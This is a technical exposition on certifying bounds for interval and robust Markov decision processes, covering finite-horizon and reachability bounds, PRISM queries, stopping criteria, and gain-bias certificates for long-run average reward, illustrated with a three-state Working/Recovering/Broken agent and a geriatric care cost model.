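For the upper bound, the two-step values are 1.92, 0.70 and 0.40. The algorithm now gives the spare 0.13 to Working first. Working takes 0.12 and reaches 0.92, Recovering takes the last 0.01 and reaches 0.07, and Broken stays at 0.01. The upper bound is

$$1+0.92\times1.92+0.07\times0.70+0.01\times0.40=2.819.$$

The same calculation gives the three-step bounds from the other two states.

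| Starting state | Lowest expected reward | Highest expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 2.525 | 2.819 |
| Recovering | 1.105 | 1.539 |
| Broken | 0.520 | 1.008 |

These bounds apply to the expected reward, but two strategies with the same expected reward can carry very different risks, as Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*. Under the worst rows above, 64 percent of runs from Working earn 3, 24.5 percent earn 2 and 11.5 percent earn only 1. One measure of this risk is the conditional value-at-risk, the average reward over a chosen share of the worst runs. For the worst tenth, its lower bound is 1, compared with 2.525 for the expected reward. Latha and colleagues show how to turn a robust MDP into a two-player game with the same distribution of rewards up to a constant factor, so methods that compute such risk measures for games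 also apply to robust MDPs.

If the agent can still choose its actions, the program computes the worst value of each action and keeps the highest:

$$v_n(s)=\max_a\Big(r(s,a)+\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v_{n-1}(s')\Big).$$

This is robust value iteration. Each update takes little computation, but without a deadline the number of updates can be very large. For robust MDPs whose sets of rows have finitely many corners, Latha and colleagues prove that finding a best policy is as hard as solving simple stochastic games, and it is an open question whether those games can be solved in polynomial time.

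### Reaching a state before a deadline

The same operators bound the probability of an event. Let $B$ be a set of target states and $A$ the states that the agent may pass through on the way. The lowest probability of reaching $B$ within $n$ moves is

$$h_n(s)=\begin{cases}1 & s\in B,\\ 0 & s\notin A\cup B,\\ (\underline T h_{n-1})(s) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $h_0$ is 1 in $B$ and 0 elsewhere. The upper operator gives the highest probability. Troffaes and Škulj get the same result by making every state outside $A$, and every target, impossible to leave. Termine and colleagues use the recursion because it extends easily to rewards.

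Suppose the target is Broken and the agent may pass through any state. The highest probability of breaking on the next move is 0.05 from Working and 0.15 from Recovering. Within two moves, the highest probability from Working is

$$0.80\times0.05+0.15\times0.15+0.05\times1=0.1125,$$

and from Recovering it is 0.2275. One more update gives 0.174 from Working. The corresponding lowest probability is 0.036, so a Working agent breaks within three moves with a probability between 0.036 and 0.174.

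### Adding up reward until something happens

For the expected reward up to the first visit to $B$, Termine and colleagues use

$$v_n(s)=\begin{cases}r(s) & s\in B,\\ r(s)+(\underline T v_{n-1})(s) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

starting from $v_0=r$. The total includes the reward of the target state itself, and it stops at the target or at the deadline, whichever comes first. Without a target, this is the calculation of the previous example, with the index lower by one.

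A different question is whether the agent reaches a target before its total reward or cost exceeds a limit. The program must then keep track of how much of the limit is left. Let $x_\rho(s)$ be the lowest probability of reaching $B$ through $A$ with a total of at most $\rho$. It is 0 if $r(s)>\rho$ or if $s$ is in neither set, and 1 if $s$ is an affordable target. Otherwise,

$$x_\rho(s)=\big(\underline T x_{\rho-r(s)}\big)(s).$$

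(The published formula subtracts the next state's reward instead of the current one's, which does not match the definition of the total.)

In the running example, this gives a probability between 0.029 and 0.162 that the agent breaks before it has earned more than 2, meaning before a third step of work. The recursion is certain to end only if every state on the way has a positive reward. Termine and colleagues argue that it always ends because the remaining limit shrinks with each step, but a Recovering agent earns nothing and can stay in Recovering, so the value of Recovering appears on both sides of its equation. With a remaining limit of 0 and the upper operator, the equation is $x=0.35x+0.15$, which gives about 0.231. A program can solve such equations directly or repeat the update until the value settles.

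### A language for the requirements

Engineers write requirements in a formal language so that they can check many of them automatically. Termine and colleagues use an extension of PCTL, a language for statements about probability. A formula about a state can use "and" and "not" to combine labels, such as "broken", with bounds on probabilities or rewards.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\underline P_{\ge b}(\Phi\,U^{\le n}\,\Psi)$ | In every allowed model, with probability at least $b$, $\Psi$ comes true within $n$ steps and $\Phi$ holds until then |
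| $\overline P_{\le b}(\Phi\,U_{\le r}\,\Psi)$ | In every allowed model, the same happens with a total reward of at most $r$ with probability at most $b$ |
| $\underline E_{\ge c}(\Phi)$ | In every allowed model, the expected reward up to the first state where $\Phi$ holds is at least $c$ |

The program evaluates the innermost part of a formula first and treats the states that satisfy it as a label in the next part.

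The negation of the formula "at least 0.4" holds even if the probability is below 0.4 in only some of the allowed models, because the formula requires a probability of at least 0.4 in all of them. An engineer who needs the probability to be below 0.4 in every model has to check that the upper probability is below 0.4.

### The cost of geriatric care

Termine and colleagues tested the reward bounds on a hospital cost model that McClean, McAlea and Millard published in 1998. A patient is either in acute care, at £100 a day, or in a long stay, at £50 a day, until discharge or death. The daily transition rates came from three departments.

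| Daily rate | Department 1 | Department 2 | Department 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute care to discharge or death | 1.750% | 3.540% | 2.810% |
| Acute care to long stay | 0.031% | 0.187% | 0.149% |
| Long stay to discharge or death | 0.120% | 0.130% | 0.180% |

Each interval runs from the lowest of the three rates to the highest, so it reflects differences between departments but not sampling error within them.

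| Expected cost in one year | Department 1 | Department 2 | Department 3 | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient starting in acute care | £5,832 | £3,372 | £4,009 | £2,910 | £6,421 |
| Patient starting in a long stay | £14,850 | £14,600 | £13,437 | £13,437 | £14,850 |

For acute patients, the bounds are wider than the range of the three departments' figures because nature can combine rates from different departments. The most expensive combination has the slow discharge of Department 1 and the frequent transfers to long stay of Department 2. For patients who start in long stay, only one rate matters, so each bound equals the figure for one department.

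The requirement was an expected cost of at most £15,000 per patient in the first year. Both upper bounds meet it, and Termine and colleagues conclude that the departments' sustainability is robust. But the long-stay bound is only 1 percent below the limit. If the daily rate of leaving a long stay were 0.114 percent instead of 0.120 percent, the cost would reach £15,000. Telling these two rates apart with 95 percent confidence would take on the order of a million patient-days of records. If the intervals included sampling error, the requirement could easily fail.

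### When the rewards are uncertain too

If each state's reward has its own interval, the lower bound on expected reward uses the lowest reward in every state. This doesn't loosen the bound, because lowering a state's reward never raises the expected total, whatever the transition probabilities are. In the running example, if a step of work earned between 0.9 and 1, the three-step lower bound would be $0.9\times2.525\approx2.27$. To check a limit on total spending, the calculation uses the highest cost in every state.

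Rewards may also depend on each other. Bacci, Hansen and Larsen (2019), in *Model Checking Constrained Markov Reward Models with Uncertainties*, let rewards be linear expressions in unknown quantities that satisfy linear constraints. Their example is a doctoral student's stress, where writing a journal paper causes at least as much stress as writing a conference paper, and the supervisor's help reduces both. With known transition probabilities, the expected total is

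$$E[\text{total reward}]=\sum_s n(s)\,r(s),$$

where $n(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$ before the end. This is linear in the rewards, so finding the lowest total is a linear program. If the transition probabilities are uncertain as well, $n(s)$ is also unknown and the expression is no longer linear. An engineer can then ignore the links between rewards and use the lowest value of each, which gives a valid but possibly looser floor.

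Bacci and colleagues also treat rewards as random quantities, such as readings from an inexact sensor. They repeatedly draw values for all the rewards, check whether the requirement holds for each draw, and estimate how often it does. A requirement that holds in 99 percent of draws may still fail for some possible rewards, so the certificate should report this result as a separate probability.

### Running the check in PRISM and Storm

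The model checker PRISM accepts interval chains and interval MDPs. According to PRISM's *Uncertain Models*, a page of the program's manual, the user asks for the lowest and highest probability of reaching a goal in an interval chain with

`Pmin=? [ F "goal" ]` and `Pmax=? [ F "goal" ]`,

where `F` means "eventually". An agent with a fixed policy needs only these two queries. For an interval MDP, the query contains two words. The first specifies whether the policy makes the probability as high or as low as possible, and the second specifies the same for nature. The right combination depends on whether the event is good or bad.

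| Bound | The developers can adopt the best policy | The policy could be any |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on success | `Pmaxmin` | `Pminmin` |
| Upper bound on failure | `Pminmax` | `Pmaxmax` |

A common mistake would be to certify an existing agent with `Pmaxmin`, whose answer holds only for the policy that PRISM finds.

For interval models, the manual lists the expected total reward until the agent reaches a target or satisfies a co-safe formula, which is a requirement that a finite run can permanently fulfil, such as visiting two places in order. It does not list the total over a fixed number of steps, but the user can compute this by adding a counter to the state and making the end of the count the target. Ten states are enough for the running example, with three copies of each original state and one state labelled "done". The queries `Rmin=? [ F "done" ]` and `Rmax=? [ F "done" ]` should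 then return 2.525 and 2.819, which is a quick test of the model file. The user can also discount by 0.99 per step by multiplying both ends of every interval by 0.99 and adding a move to "done" with probability 0.01.

PRISM follows a convention, described by Suilen and colleagues, of assigning an infinite reward to states from which the agent might never reach the target. An agent that gets stuck and earns nothing could then appear to have an infinite reward, so the user should first check that the agent reaches the target with probability 1. A counter or a discount guarantees that it does.

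In a late 2024 survey, Suilen and colleagues described PRISM and Storm as having basic support for interval MDPs, with PRISM's slightly more advanced. They named discounted reward and temporal requirements as areas where tools needed to improve. Storm can bound reachability probabilities, as the board-game example in the 2026 tutorial by Volk and colleagues shows. IntervalMDP.jl handles reachability and discounted reward.

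### Knowing when to stop

If there is a deadline of $n$ steps, the program makes a fixed number of updates; otherwise it has to repeat the update until the values converge. Troffaes and Škulj left open how many updates that takes. Termine and colleagues cite a 2019 proof that the hitting probabilities converge, but convergence alone does not provide a stopping rule.

Many programs stop when the values barely change between updates. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) notes that PRISM does this and can stop too early with a wrong answer. Suppose an agent leaves a certain state with a probability of one in ten million per step, and half of these exits lead to failure. The true probability of eventual failure is 0.5. Starting from zero, the first update raises the estimate to only 0.00000005. A program that stops when the change is below one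 millionth would stop here and report a failure probability near zero.

The error is less dangerous for a reward floor. If rewards are never negative and the values start at zero, each update gives a number at or below the true lower expectation, apart from rounding. Stopping early then makes the floor lower than necessary but still valid. For an upper bound on failure or cost, stopping early can give a number that is too low to be a valid bound.

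Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid the problem by computing two sequences, one that rises from below the true value and one that falls from above it. The program stops when the gap between them is small enough. In the four-state example from Troffaes and Škulj, with the six-step deadline removed, the lowest probability of reaching the target from the first starting state is about 0.488. After six updates, the lower sequence has reached 0.481 and the upper one 0.505, so the true value is known to within 0.024. For the agent that leaves its state once in ten million steps, this method would need about 140 million updates to narrow the gap to one millionth, but the program would not report a wrong answer in the meantime.

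The upper sequence can stay above the true value if the agent can loop forever without earning reward. Suppose the agent can either take a reward of 1 and finish, or wait and choose again. The true value is 1, but if the upper sequence starts at 5, waiting always appears to be worth 5, so the estimate never falls. The solution is to find every group of states in which the agent can remain forever without earning anything, merge it into one state, and delete the option of remaining there. This works when every allowed model has the same possible transitions. Otherwise, nature might be able to trap the agent in one part of a group, so the group's states could have different values.

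The guarantee adds little time in practice. On four interval models with between 20,736 and 217,155 states, Meggendorfer and colleagues' program took 52 to 88 seconds to reduce the gap to one millionth, while PRISM took 25 to 111 seconds without a guarantee. The answers agreed in all four cases. The program also handles the long-run average reward, which PRISM does not support for these models.

### Requirements about the whole run

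Some requirements concern the whole future, such as "the agent always returns to work eventually" or "from some point on, the drone stays in the target area". The usual method combines the model with an automaton that tracks the requirement. Bahmani and colleagues (September 2026) show that the next step depends on whether any interval includes zero.

A model is called stable if the probability interval of every possible move excludes zero, so that nature's choice of probabilities cannot change which moves are possible. The program can then find the groups of states where the agent can remain forever and meet the requirement without using the probabilities. It then uses the ordering algorithm to compute the lowest probability of reaching one of these groups.

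The running example is stable, and the agent keeps returning to Working with probability 1. If the interval for the move from Broken to Working were 0 to 0.40 instead of 0.20 to 0.40, Nature could set the probability to 0 and leave the agent Broken forever. Since the agent is certain to break eventually, the lowest probability of always returning to Working would then fall from 1 to 0, whereas an interval with a lower bound of 0.0001 would keep it at 1.

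The engineer needs a positive lower bound on the restart probability that holds at every step, either from data or from knowledge of the system. Knowing only that the probability is always above zero isn't enough. If it were 0.2 on the first attempt and halved on each later one, the agent would have about a 65 percent chance of never restarting.

When an interval includes zero, the problem becomes a game between the agent and nature. In one example from Bahmani and colleagues, the agent can guarantee a 2/3 probability of meeting the requirement, but only a 1/3 probability of reaching a state where success is certain. Nature can keep it from getting there by forever sending it back to an earlier state, but such a run also meets the requirement. A program that computed only the probability of reaching certain success would return half the true value.

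The automaton may have to change as well. Some automata make guesses, for example that the last failure has already happened. In a stable model, these guesses only have to work when outcomes are random. If intervals include zero, they must also work against an opponent who reacts to them, which can require a much larger automaton.

Bahmani and colleagues give two algorithms for stable models. The first computes a lower and an upper sequence, but shrinks the upper one slightly at each update so that the two meet. The upper sequence is therefore not a true upper bound, but the result is always at or below the true value, so it can serve as a floor. The second algorithm starts with some choice of rows for nature, finds the agent's best policy against it, replaces the rows with the worst ones for the resulting values, and repeats. Its values fall towards the exact answer, so stopping early would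 give a floor that is too high.

The tests used models of a drone and a spacecraft, divided into regions. The drone models had 787 to 2,430 states and up to 14.9 million transitions, and the spacecraft models had 3,200 to 7,200 states and up to 6 million. Both algorithms handled these sizes on a computing cluster with eight processors per job. Requirements that combined staying at the goal with never getting stuck were among the slowest. The paper's main text describes the second algorithm as sometimes slower, but its appendix reports that it was faster on every model. All the test models were stable, so the results do not show how the method scales when intervals include zero.

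Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs*, solve that case exactly. For a fixed policy, their method takes polynomial time. It first finds the groups of states where nature can violate the requirement for certain, and then computes the lowest probability of avoiding them. Instead of looking for the unknown probabilities directly, it uses the expected number of visits $x_s$ to each state and the expected number of times $f_{s,s'}$ that the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$. In an interval model, these satisfy

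$$\sum_{s'}f_{s,s'}=x_s,\qquad l(s,s')\,x_s\le f_{s,s'}\le u(s,s')\,x_s,$$

and the visits to a state must equal the moves into it, plus one for the starting state. All these conditions are linear, so one linear program gives the exact answer for each starting state, without a stopping rule.

If the policy is not fixed, Asadi and colleagues improve it step by step and solve such programs for each new policy. With a two-minute limit on an ordinary computer, their method solved stock-control models with up to about 1,200 states, while a method that lists all the corners of the allowed rows ran out of time at a few hundred. On a grid world where each action has at most three possible outcomes, listing the corners was about ten times faster than their method and worked for more than 10,000 states.

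## Bounding the long-run average reward

An agent that runs indefinitely can earn unlimited total reward, so the useful lower bound is on its gain, the long-run average reward per step. For the three-state agent, the intervals allow gains from about 0.605 to about 0.885. Given one extra number for each state, anyone can check the lower bound with a few multiplications.

### One distant moment or the average over time

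Studies of imprecise Markov chains have often bounded the expected reward at a single moment in the distant future rather than the long-run average. In most ordinary Markov chains, the two converge to the same number. An exception is a system that switches between two states at every step, where the expected reward alternates forever but the average converges to the midpoint of the two rewards.

With intervals, the two quantities can have different limits. T'Joens and De Bock show this with the earlier system that is either Available or in Maintenance, where maintenance lasts one step and nature can choose any probability of entering it. For any distant moment, nature can keep the system Available until the step before and then send it to Maintenance, so the highest probability of being in Maintenance at that moment is 1. But the system is always Available after a step of maintenance, so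 the highest long-run average share of time in Maintenance is 1/2.

If the system earns 1 when Available and 0 in Maintenance, the floor for a distant moment is 0 and the floor for the average is 1/2. In general, when both limits exist,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\underline E\big[r(X_n)\big]\;\le\;\lim_{n\to\infty}\underline E\Big[\frac1n\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}r(X_t)\Big].$$

The left side is also a valid lower bound on the average, but it can be far too low because it lets nature use a different plan for each moment, while a real system follows one plan for the whole run. In the running example, the two sides are equal because the same rows are worst at every step.

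The bound for a distant moment also depends on how the unknown probabilities may vary. If the probability $q$ of entering maintenance is fixed and the system starts Available, it is in Maintenance after $n$ steps with probability

$$\frac{q}{1+q}\big(1-(-q)^n\big).$$

For odd $n$ this reaches 1 at $q=1$, but for even $n$ it is below 1/2 for every $q$. Its upper bound therefore does not converge as $n$ grows, but the upper bound on the average tends to 1/2 whether the probabilities are fixed or change.

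### When the starting state does not matter

T'Joens and De Bock show that the bounds on the average have limits that are the same for every starting state exactly when two conditions hold. The first concerns a graph with an arrow from one state to another whenever the upper probability of that move is above zero. At least one state must be reachable along the arrows from every state, and all such states form the "top class". The second condition is that from any state outside the top class, the agent has a positive probability of eventually entering it, whatever nature does.

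Both parts are necessary for the result to hold for every reward. If no state is reachable from everywhere, there are at least two groups of states that the agent can never leave. A reward of 1 in one group and 0 in the other then makes the average depend on where the agent starts. If nature can keep the agent out of the top class forever, a reward that differs inside and outside the class also makes the average depend on the starting state. For the expected reward at a single step to converge over time, the top class must also not force the agent into a regular cycle.

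The three-state agent meets the condition because each of its states can reach the others. Meeting the condition does not ensure a high floor. In the earlier variant, where the lower bound on restarts is zero, nature can keep the agent Broken forever, so the floor is 0 from every state even though the condition still holds.

Under the same condition, T'Joens and De Bock prove that all three readings of the intervals give the same limit, so the engineer does not need to choose between them for this quantity. When the arrows connect every state to every other, they find a value for each state such that one more step of the worst-case calculation adds the same constant to every value. In an interval model, nature can then pick the row that is worst for these values and keep it permanently, which makes the agent's long-run average reward equal to that constant.

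### A certificate with one inequality per state

The constant in that proof is the gain, and the state values are the bias, which measures how much a starting state is worth beyond the gain. They give a floor that holds over any number of steps. Suppose that a number $g$ and a function $h$ satisfy

$$g+h(s)\;\le\;r(s)+\min_{p\in\mathcal P_s}\sum_{s'}p(s')h(s')\qquad\text{for every state } s.$$

Then, for every starting state and every $N$,

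$$E\Big[\frac1N\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}r(X_t)\Big]\;\ge\;g-\frac{\max h-\min h}{N},$$

even if nature chooses each row in response to the whole history.

To prove this, consider step $t$. Whatever row nature picks, the expected bias of the next state is at least the minimum in the first inequality. Therefore

$$r(X_t)\;\ge\;g+h(X_t)-E\big[h(X_{t+1})\mid X_0,\dots,X_t\big].$$

Taking expectations and adding up the first $N$ steps cancels all the bias terms except the first and the last:

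$$E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}r(X_t)\Big]\;\ge\;Ng+h(X_0)-E\big[h(X_N)\big].$$

The difference between the last two terms is at worst $\min h-\max h$, and dividing by $N$ gives the result.

In the running example, the best possible $g$ is $26/43\approx0.605$, with a bias of 3.023 for Working, 1.395 for Recovering and 0 for Broken. These values turn all three inequalities into equalities. A published certificate should round $g$ down, because the inequality for Broken fails with $g=0.605$, where $0.2\times3.023$ is 0.6046. The following rounded values work.

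| State | Bias $h$ | $g+h$ with $g=0.604$ | Reward plus worst expected bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 3.02 | 3.624 | $1+0.80\times3.02+0.15\times1.39=3.6245$ |
| Recovering | 1.39 | 1.994 | $0.50\times3.02+0.35\times1.39=1.9965$ |
| Broken | 0 | 0.604 | $0.20\times3.02=0.604$ |

The difference between the largest and smallest bias determines how quickly the guaranteed average reward approaches the gain. Starting from Broken, the expected average is at least 0.574 over 100 steps and at least 0.601 over 1,000. Starting from Working, it is at least the gain over any number of steps, because no state has a higher bias than Working.

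For an upper bound, both inequalities change direction and the best row replaces the worst. With $g\approx0.885$ and biases of about 2.212, 0.885 and 0, equality again holds in all three states.

### Finding the gain and the bias

A certificate is valid no matter where its numbers came from, so a second team can check it without trusting the program that produced it. In fact, every choice of $h$ gives a valid floor:

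$$g=\min_s\Big(r(s)+\min_{p\in\mathcal P_s}\sum_{s'}p(s')h(s')-h(s)\Big).$$

An engineer can therefore stop the finite-horizon calculation after any update and use the smallest increase across the states as a valid floor on the long-run average reward. No valid floor can be higher than the largest increase. The worst-case rewards over three steps were 2.525, 1.105 and 0.520. One more update raises them to 3.212, 1.727 and 0.921, increases of 0.687, 0.622 and 0.401. After 21 updates, all three increases lie between 0.6038 and 0.6050.

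A linear program can also find the best certificate directly, by maximizing $g$ subject to the inequality holding at every corner of each set of allowed rows. Each of these constraints is linear in $g$ and $h$.

A tool that handles only discounted reward is enough too. Let $v$ be the worst-case discounted values with discount factor $\gamma$, so that $v(s)=r(s)+\gamma\min_p\sum_{s'} p(s')v(s')$, and set $h=\gamma v$. Then

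$$r(s)+\min_{p\in\mathcal P_s}\sum_{s'}p(s')h(s')=v(s)=h(s)+(1-\gamma)v(s),$$

so $g=(1-\gamma)\min_s v(s)$ is a valid floor on the gain. In the running example it is about 0.585 for $\gamma=0.99$ and about 0.603 for $\gamma=0.999$. Wang, Velasquez and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, use the same connection in an algorithm that raises the discount factor towards 1 as it runs, and prove that its estimates converge to the worst-case gain. They assume that every allowed chain has only one group of states in which it can end up.

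### When a lower bound reaches zero

The gain can change abruptly when a probability becomes zero. Wang and Atia (2026) give a small example in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*. An agent earns nothing in its first state and moves with probability $\varepsilon$ per step to a state where it earns 1 per step forever. Its gain is 1 for every $\varepsilon > 0$, because it is certain to reach the second state eventually, but 0 when $\varepsilon = 0$, because it never gets there.

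If an interval for $\varepsilon$ starts at one in a million, the floor on the gain is 1, though the agent may have to wait a million steps on average. The wait appears in the bias. The certificate needs $h=-1/\varepsilon$ in the first state and $h=0$ in the second, and the floor over $N$ steps is

$$1-\frac{1}{\varepsilon N}.$$

The average reward is 0 after a million steps and 0.99 after a hundred million. The gain alone doesn't show this delay, so a certificate should also state the range of the bias.

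The running example would have such a jump if the agent first had to pass through an Installing state with no reward. From Installing, the lowest gain would be 0.605 if the lower bound on the probability of finishing the installation were positive, however small, and 0 if it were zero. Installation happens only once, and a single finite delay does not affect an average over unlimited time. The lower bound on the probability of a restart from Broken causes no jump at zero, because the agent keeps returning to Broken and slower restarts reduce the average gradually. Lowering that bound from 0.20 to 0.01 would reduce the lowest gain from 0.605 to 0.103, and at 0.001 the gain would be 0.012.

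A small chance of permanent failure causes a jump in the opposite direction, since any positive probability of it lowers the gain to 0. If the data only limit that probability to 0.0003 per step, as in the earlier example, the long-run floor is 0, but the engineer can still certify a limited period. An agent that earns 1 per step until it fails has an expected average over 1,000 steps of at least

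$$\frac{1-(1-0.0003)^{1000}}{0.0003\times1000}\approx0.864.$$

Discontinuities like these also explain why nature may have no worst choice if the set of rows is curved. Suppose an agent earns 1 in its present state, and nature chooses a number $x$ between 0 and 0.5. At each step the agent moves to a permanent reward of 0 with probability $x$, moves to a permanent reward of 1 with probability $x^2$, and otherwise stays where it is. For positive $x$, its gain is the probability of reaching the good state, $x^2/(x+x^2)=x/(1+x)$, which approaches 0 as $x$ does. But at $x=0$ the agent never moves and its gain is 1, so no choice of $x$ makes the gain 0. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023), in *Beyond discounted returns*, point out that earlier work had overlooked this possibility.

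Intervals avoid the difficulty because each set of rows has finitely many corners, and some combination of corners is always the worst case. Wang and Atia prove that a finite gain and bias then solve the exact equations. They prove the same for curved sets in which every probability is either zero or above some fixed positive number.

One common curved set contains all rows whose relative entropy from an estimated row is at most a chosen radius. Relative entropy measures how different two probability distributions are. Any row that removes a move with an estimated probability of 0.03 has a relative entropy of at least $-\ln(0.97)\approx0.0305$, so with a smaller radius that move remains possible in every allowed row. If the radius is too small to remove any move in the model, a solution exists. Wang and Atia show that a solution may not exist once the radius is large enough to remove a move.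 The inequalities hold for curved sets whether or not a solution exists, so a floor found through discounted values is still valid.

### Gains that depend on the starting state

Suppose an agent spends one step in Setup with no reward and then settles permanently into one of two configurations. The good one earns 0.9 per step and the poor one 0.5. The probability of reaching the good one is between 0.6 and 0.8. The lowest gain from Setup is then

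$$0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.5=0.74.$$

A certificate with a single $g$ cannot give more than 0.5, because it must also hold for an agent that starts in the poor configuration.

To certify a separate gain $g(s)$ for each state, it isn't enough to replace $g$ by $g(s)$ in the earlier inequality. One could claim a gain of 5 from Setup by giving Setup a bias of $-5$ and the other two states a bias of 0. The inequality would hold, since $5-5\le0$, but the claim is absurd. A second condition is needed, which limits the gain of each state to what its successors can provide:

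$$g(s)\le\min_{p\in\mathcal P_s}\sum_{s'}p(s')g(s'),\qquad g(s)+h(s)\le r(s)+\min_{p\in\mathcal P_s}\sum_{s'}p(s')h(s').$$

The first condition means that the expected gain of the agent's current state never falls as the agent moves. Summing the second condition over $N$ steps then shows that the expected average reward from $s$ is at least $g(s)$ minus $1/N$ times the range of the bias. In the example, both conditions hold with $g(\text{Setup})=0.74$, $h(\text{Setup})=-0.74$ and a bias of 0 in the two configurations.

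Wang and Atia's equations place weaker requirements on nature's rows, because the bias equation applies only to rows that minimize the expected gain. If nature chose another row, it might reduce the agent's short-term reward, but it would also raise the agent's expected gain. Since the gain cannot keep rising, Wang and Atia show that such choices do not lower the long-run average. For an interval model, a program can make their solution satisfy the two inequalities above by adding a large enough multiple of $g$ to $h$.

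For a fixed policy, their solution also yields a single set of rows that minimizes the long-run average reward from every starting state. An engineer can simulate the agent with these rows to see how it reaches that minimum.

### Finding the policy with the highest floor

If the agent can still choose its actions and the gain is the same from every state, the equation for the best guaranteed gain is

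$$g+h(s)=\max_a\Big(r(s,a)+\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')h(s')\Big).$$

*Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (Wang and Si, 2025) proves that any solution gives the best average reward the agent can guarantee against a nature with memory. The agent needs no memory to achieve it. The paper also gives two conditions, either of which ensures that a solution exists. Both use the standard notion of a weakly communicating MDP, in which the decision-maker can get from any state to any other, apart from some states that the system eventually leaves for good under every policy.

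The first condition requires nature's decision problem to be weakly communicating for every stationary policy of the agent. The second requires the agent's decision problem to be weakly communicating for every fixed choice of rows. It also requires that the agent may randomize and that any mixture of two allowed rows is allowed, as it is with intervals. Earlier results required every policy and every choice of rows to lead to a single long-run group of states. Wang and Si note that this requirement can fail in inventory control and in assigning staff to queues, where a poor policy may keep the system in a small part of its state space.

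Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that when nature chooses the transition probabilities separately for every state and action, as in interval MDPs, some policy without memory or randomness guarantees the highest possible average reward. This holds even if the gain differs between starting states. If nature's choices for different actions in one state are linked, a best policy may need memory or may not exist.

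Wang and Atia prove that a single such policy is best from every starting state, and they give an algorithm for finding it. The algorithm first applies the worst-case update $N$ times, starting from zero, and divides the result by $N$ to estimate the gains. It then applies $N$ more updates, each time subtracting the estimated gains and pulling the values back towards where the first phase ended. The final values determine the policy. For interval models, the error in the gains shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, and the policy is exactly optimal after some finite number of updates.

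That number is generally unknown in advance, but an engineer can stop at any point and use the fixed-policy certificate to compute a lower bound on the resulting policy's gain. In tests on three models with three to six states, the algorithm found the best policy each time. A version that ignored the uncertainty chose policies with lower worst-case gains.

Another approach is to choose a discount factor so close to 1 that the best discounted policy also has the best average. Suppose one action earns 10 immediately and then 0.60 per step forever, while another earns nothing at first and then 0.61 per step. The second has the higher gain, but it has the higher discounted reward only if

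$$\frac{0.01\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}>10,$$

which means $\gamma>0.999$. With the common choice of 0.99, a program would pick the wrong action. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, derive a bound on how close to 1 the discount factor has to be. Any method for discounted problems then also finds a policy with the best average, though a factor very close to 1 can make it slow.

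For some curved sets, no policy is best for all discount factors near 1, because the discounted values of two policies can keep overtaking each other as the factor approaches 1. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that this cannot happen for sets described by fairly simple functions. These sets include intervals and almost all others used in practice. They also give three algorithms that converge to the best average for such sets, but whether an efficient algorithm exists is a long-standing open problem. This problem does not affect engineers who only want to certify a finished agent, because the linear program for a fixed policy is easy to solve.

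### How much data the floor requires

The floor on the gain has the same confidence level as the intervals. The bias shows how much of the floor is lost to sampling error. Suppose the engineer computes a gain $\hat g$ and a bias $\hat h$ from the estimated probabilities alone, and the sum of the absolute errors in each row is at most $d$. Such an error can lower the expected bias of the next state by at most $d/2$ times the range of $\hat h$, so the true gain is at least

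$$\hat g-\frac d2\big(\max\hat h-\min\hat h\big).$$

Take the earlier log, with 870 of 1,000 steps from Working staying there, 100 leading to Recovering and 30 to Broken. Suppose that 1,000 steps from Recovering split into 600, 300 and 100 in the same order, and that 300 of 1,000 steps from Broken led to Working. The estimated gain is 0.775 and the bias has a range of 2.58. Hoeffding's intervals allow an error of 0.054 in each probability, so $d/2$ is 0.054 and the floor is

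$$0.775-0.054\times2.58\approx0.636.$$

In this case the formula gives the same floor as the exact calculation. In the worst case, 0.054 of the probability moves from Working to Broken in every row.

To reduce the loss from 0.139 to 0.01, the engineer would need about 190,000 samples per state. The number grows with the square of the bias range, so agents that recover slowly need much more data. If only 3 percent of the steps from Broken led to Working, the range would be 12.7 instead of 2.58, and the same precision would take about 24 times as many samples.

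The earlier warning about stopping early also applies to long-run average reward, and the 2022 method by Agarwal and others is one of those with a faulty proof. Confidence sequences solve the problem without changing the gain and bias calculation, because the certificate is valid as long as the set of transition rows contains the true ones.

Much of the recent statistical work assumes that the real system may differ from a reference system by up to a chosen distance. It studies how many samples of the reference system a learner needs to find a policy that is nearly the best under that difference. Wang and Atia cite several examples, including *Sample complexity of distributionally robust average-reward reinforcement learning* by Chen, Wang and Si (2025). More samples improve the estimate of the reference system but do not reduce the chosen distance. The resulting guarantee covers a change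 in the environment of up to that size, whereas intervals from a log cover only sampling error.

### What the floor implies for a single run

A floor on the expected average could in principle hide a mixture of very good and very bad runs. The single-$g$ certificate rules this out in the long run. Define a running score

$$M_n=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big(r(X_t)-g\big)+h(X_n)-h(X_0).$$

The certificate's inequality means that the expected change in this score is never negative, whatever nature does. De Cooman and colleagues prove a law of large numbers for such scores when their changes are bounded. It implies that $M_n/n$ has a lower limit of at least zero with probability 1 in every allowed process. Since $h$ is bounded, the bias terms vanish after division by $n$, and therefore

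$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}r(X_t)\ge g\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

If many copies of the three-state agent ran forever, essentially all of them would have a long-run average reward of at least 0.604, even if their environments reacted to everything they did.

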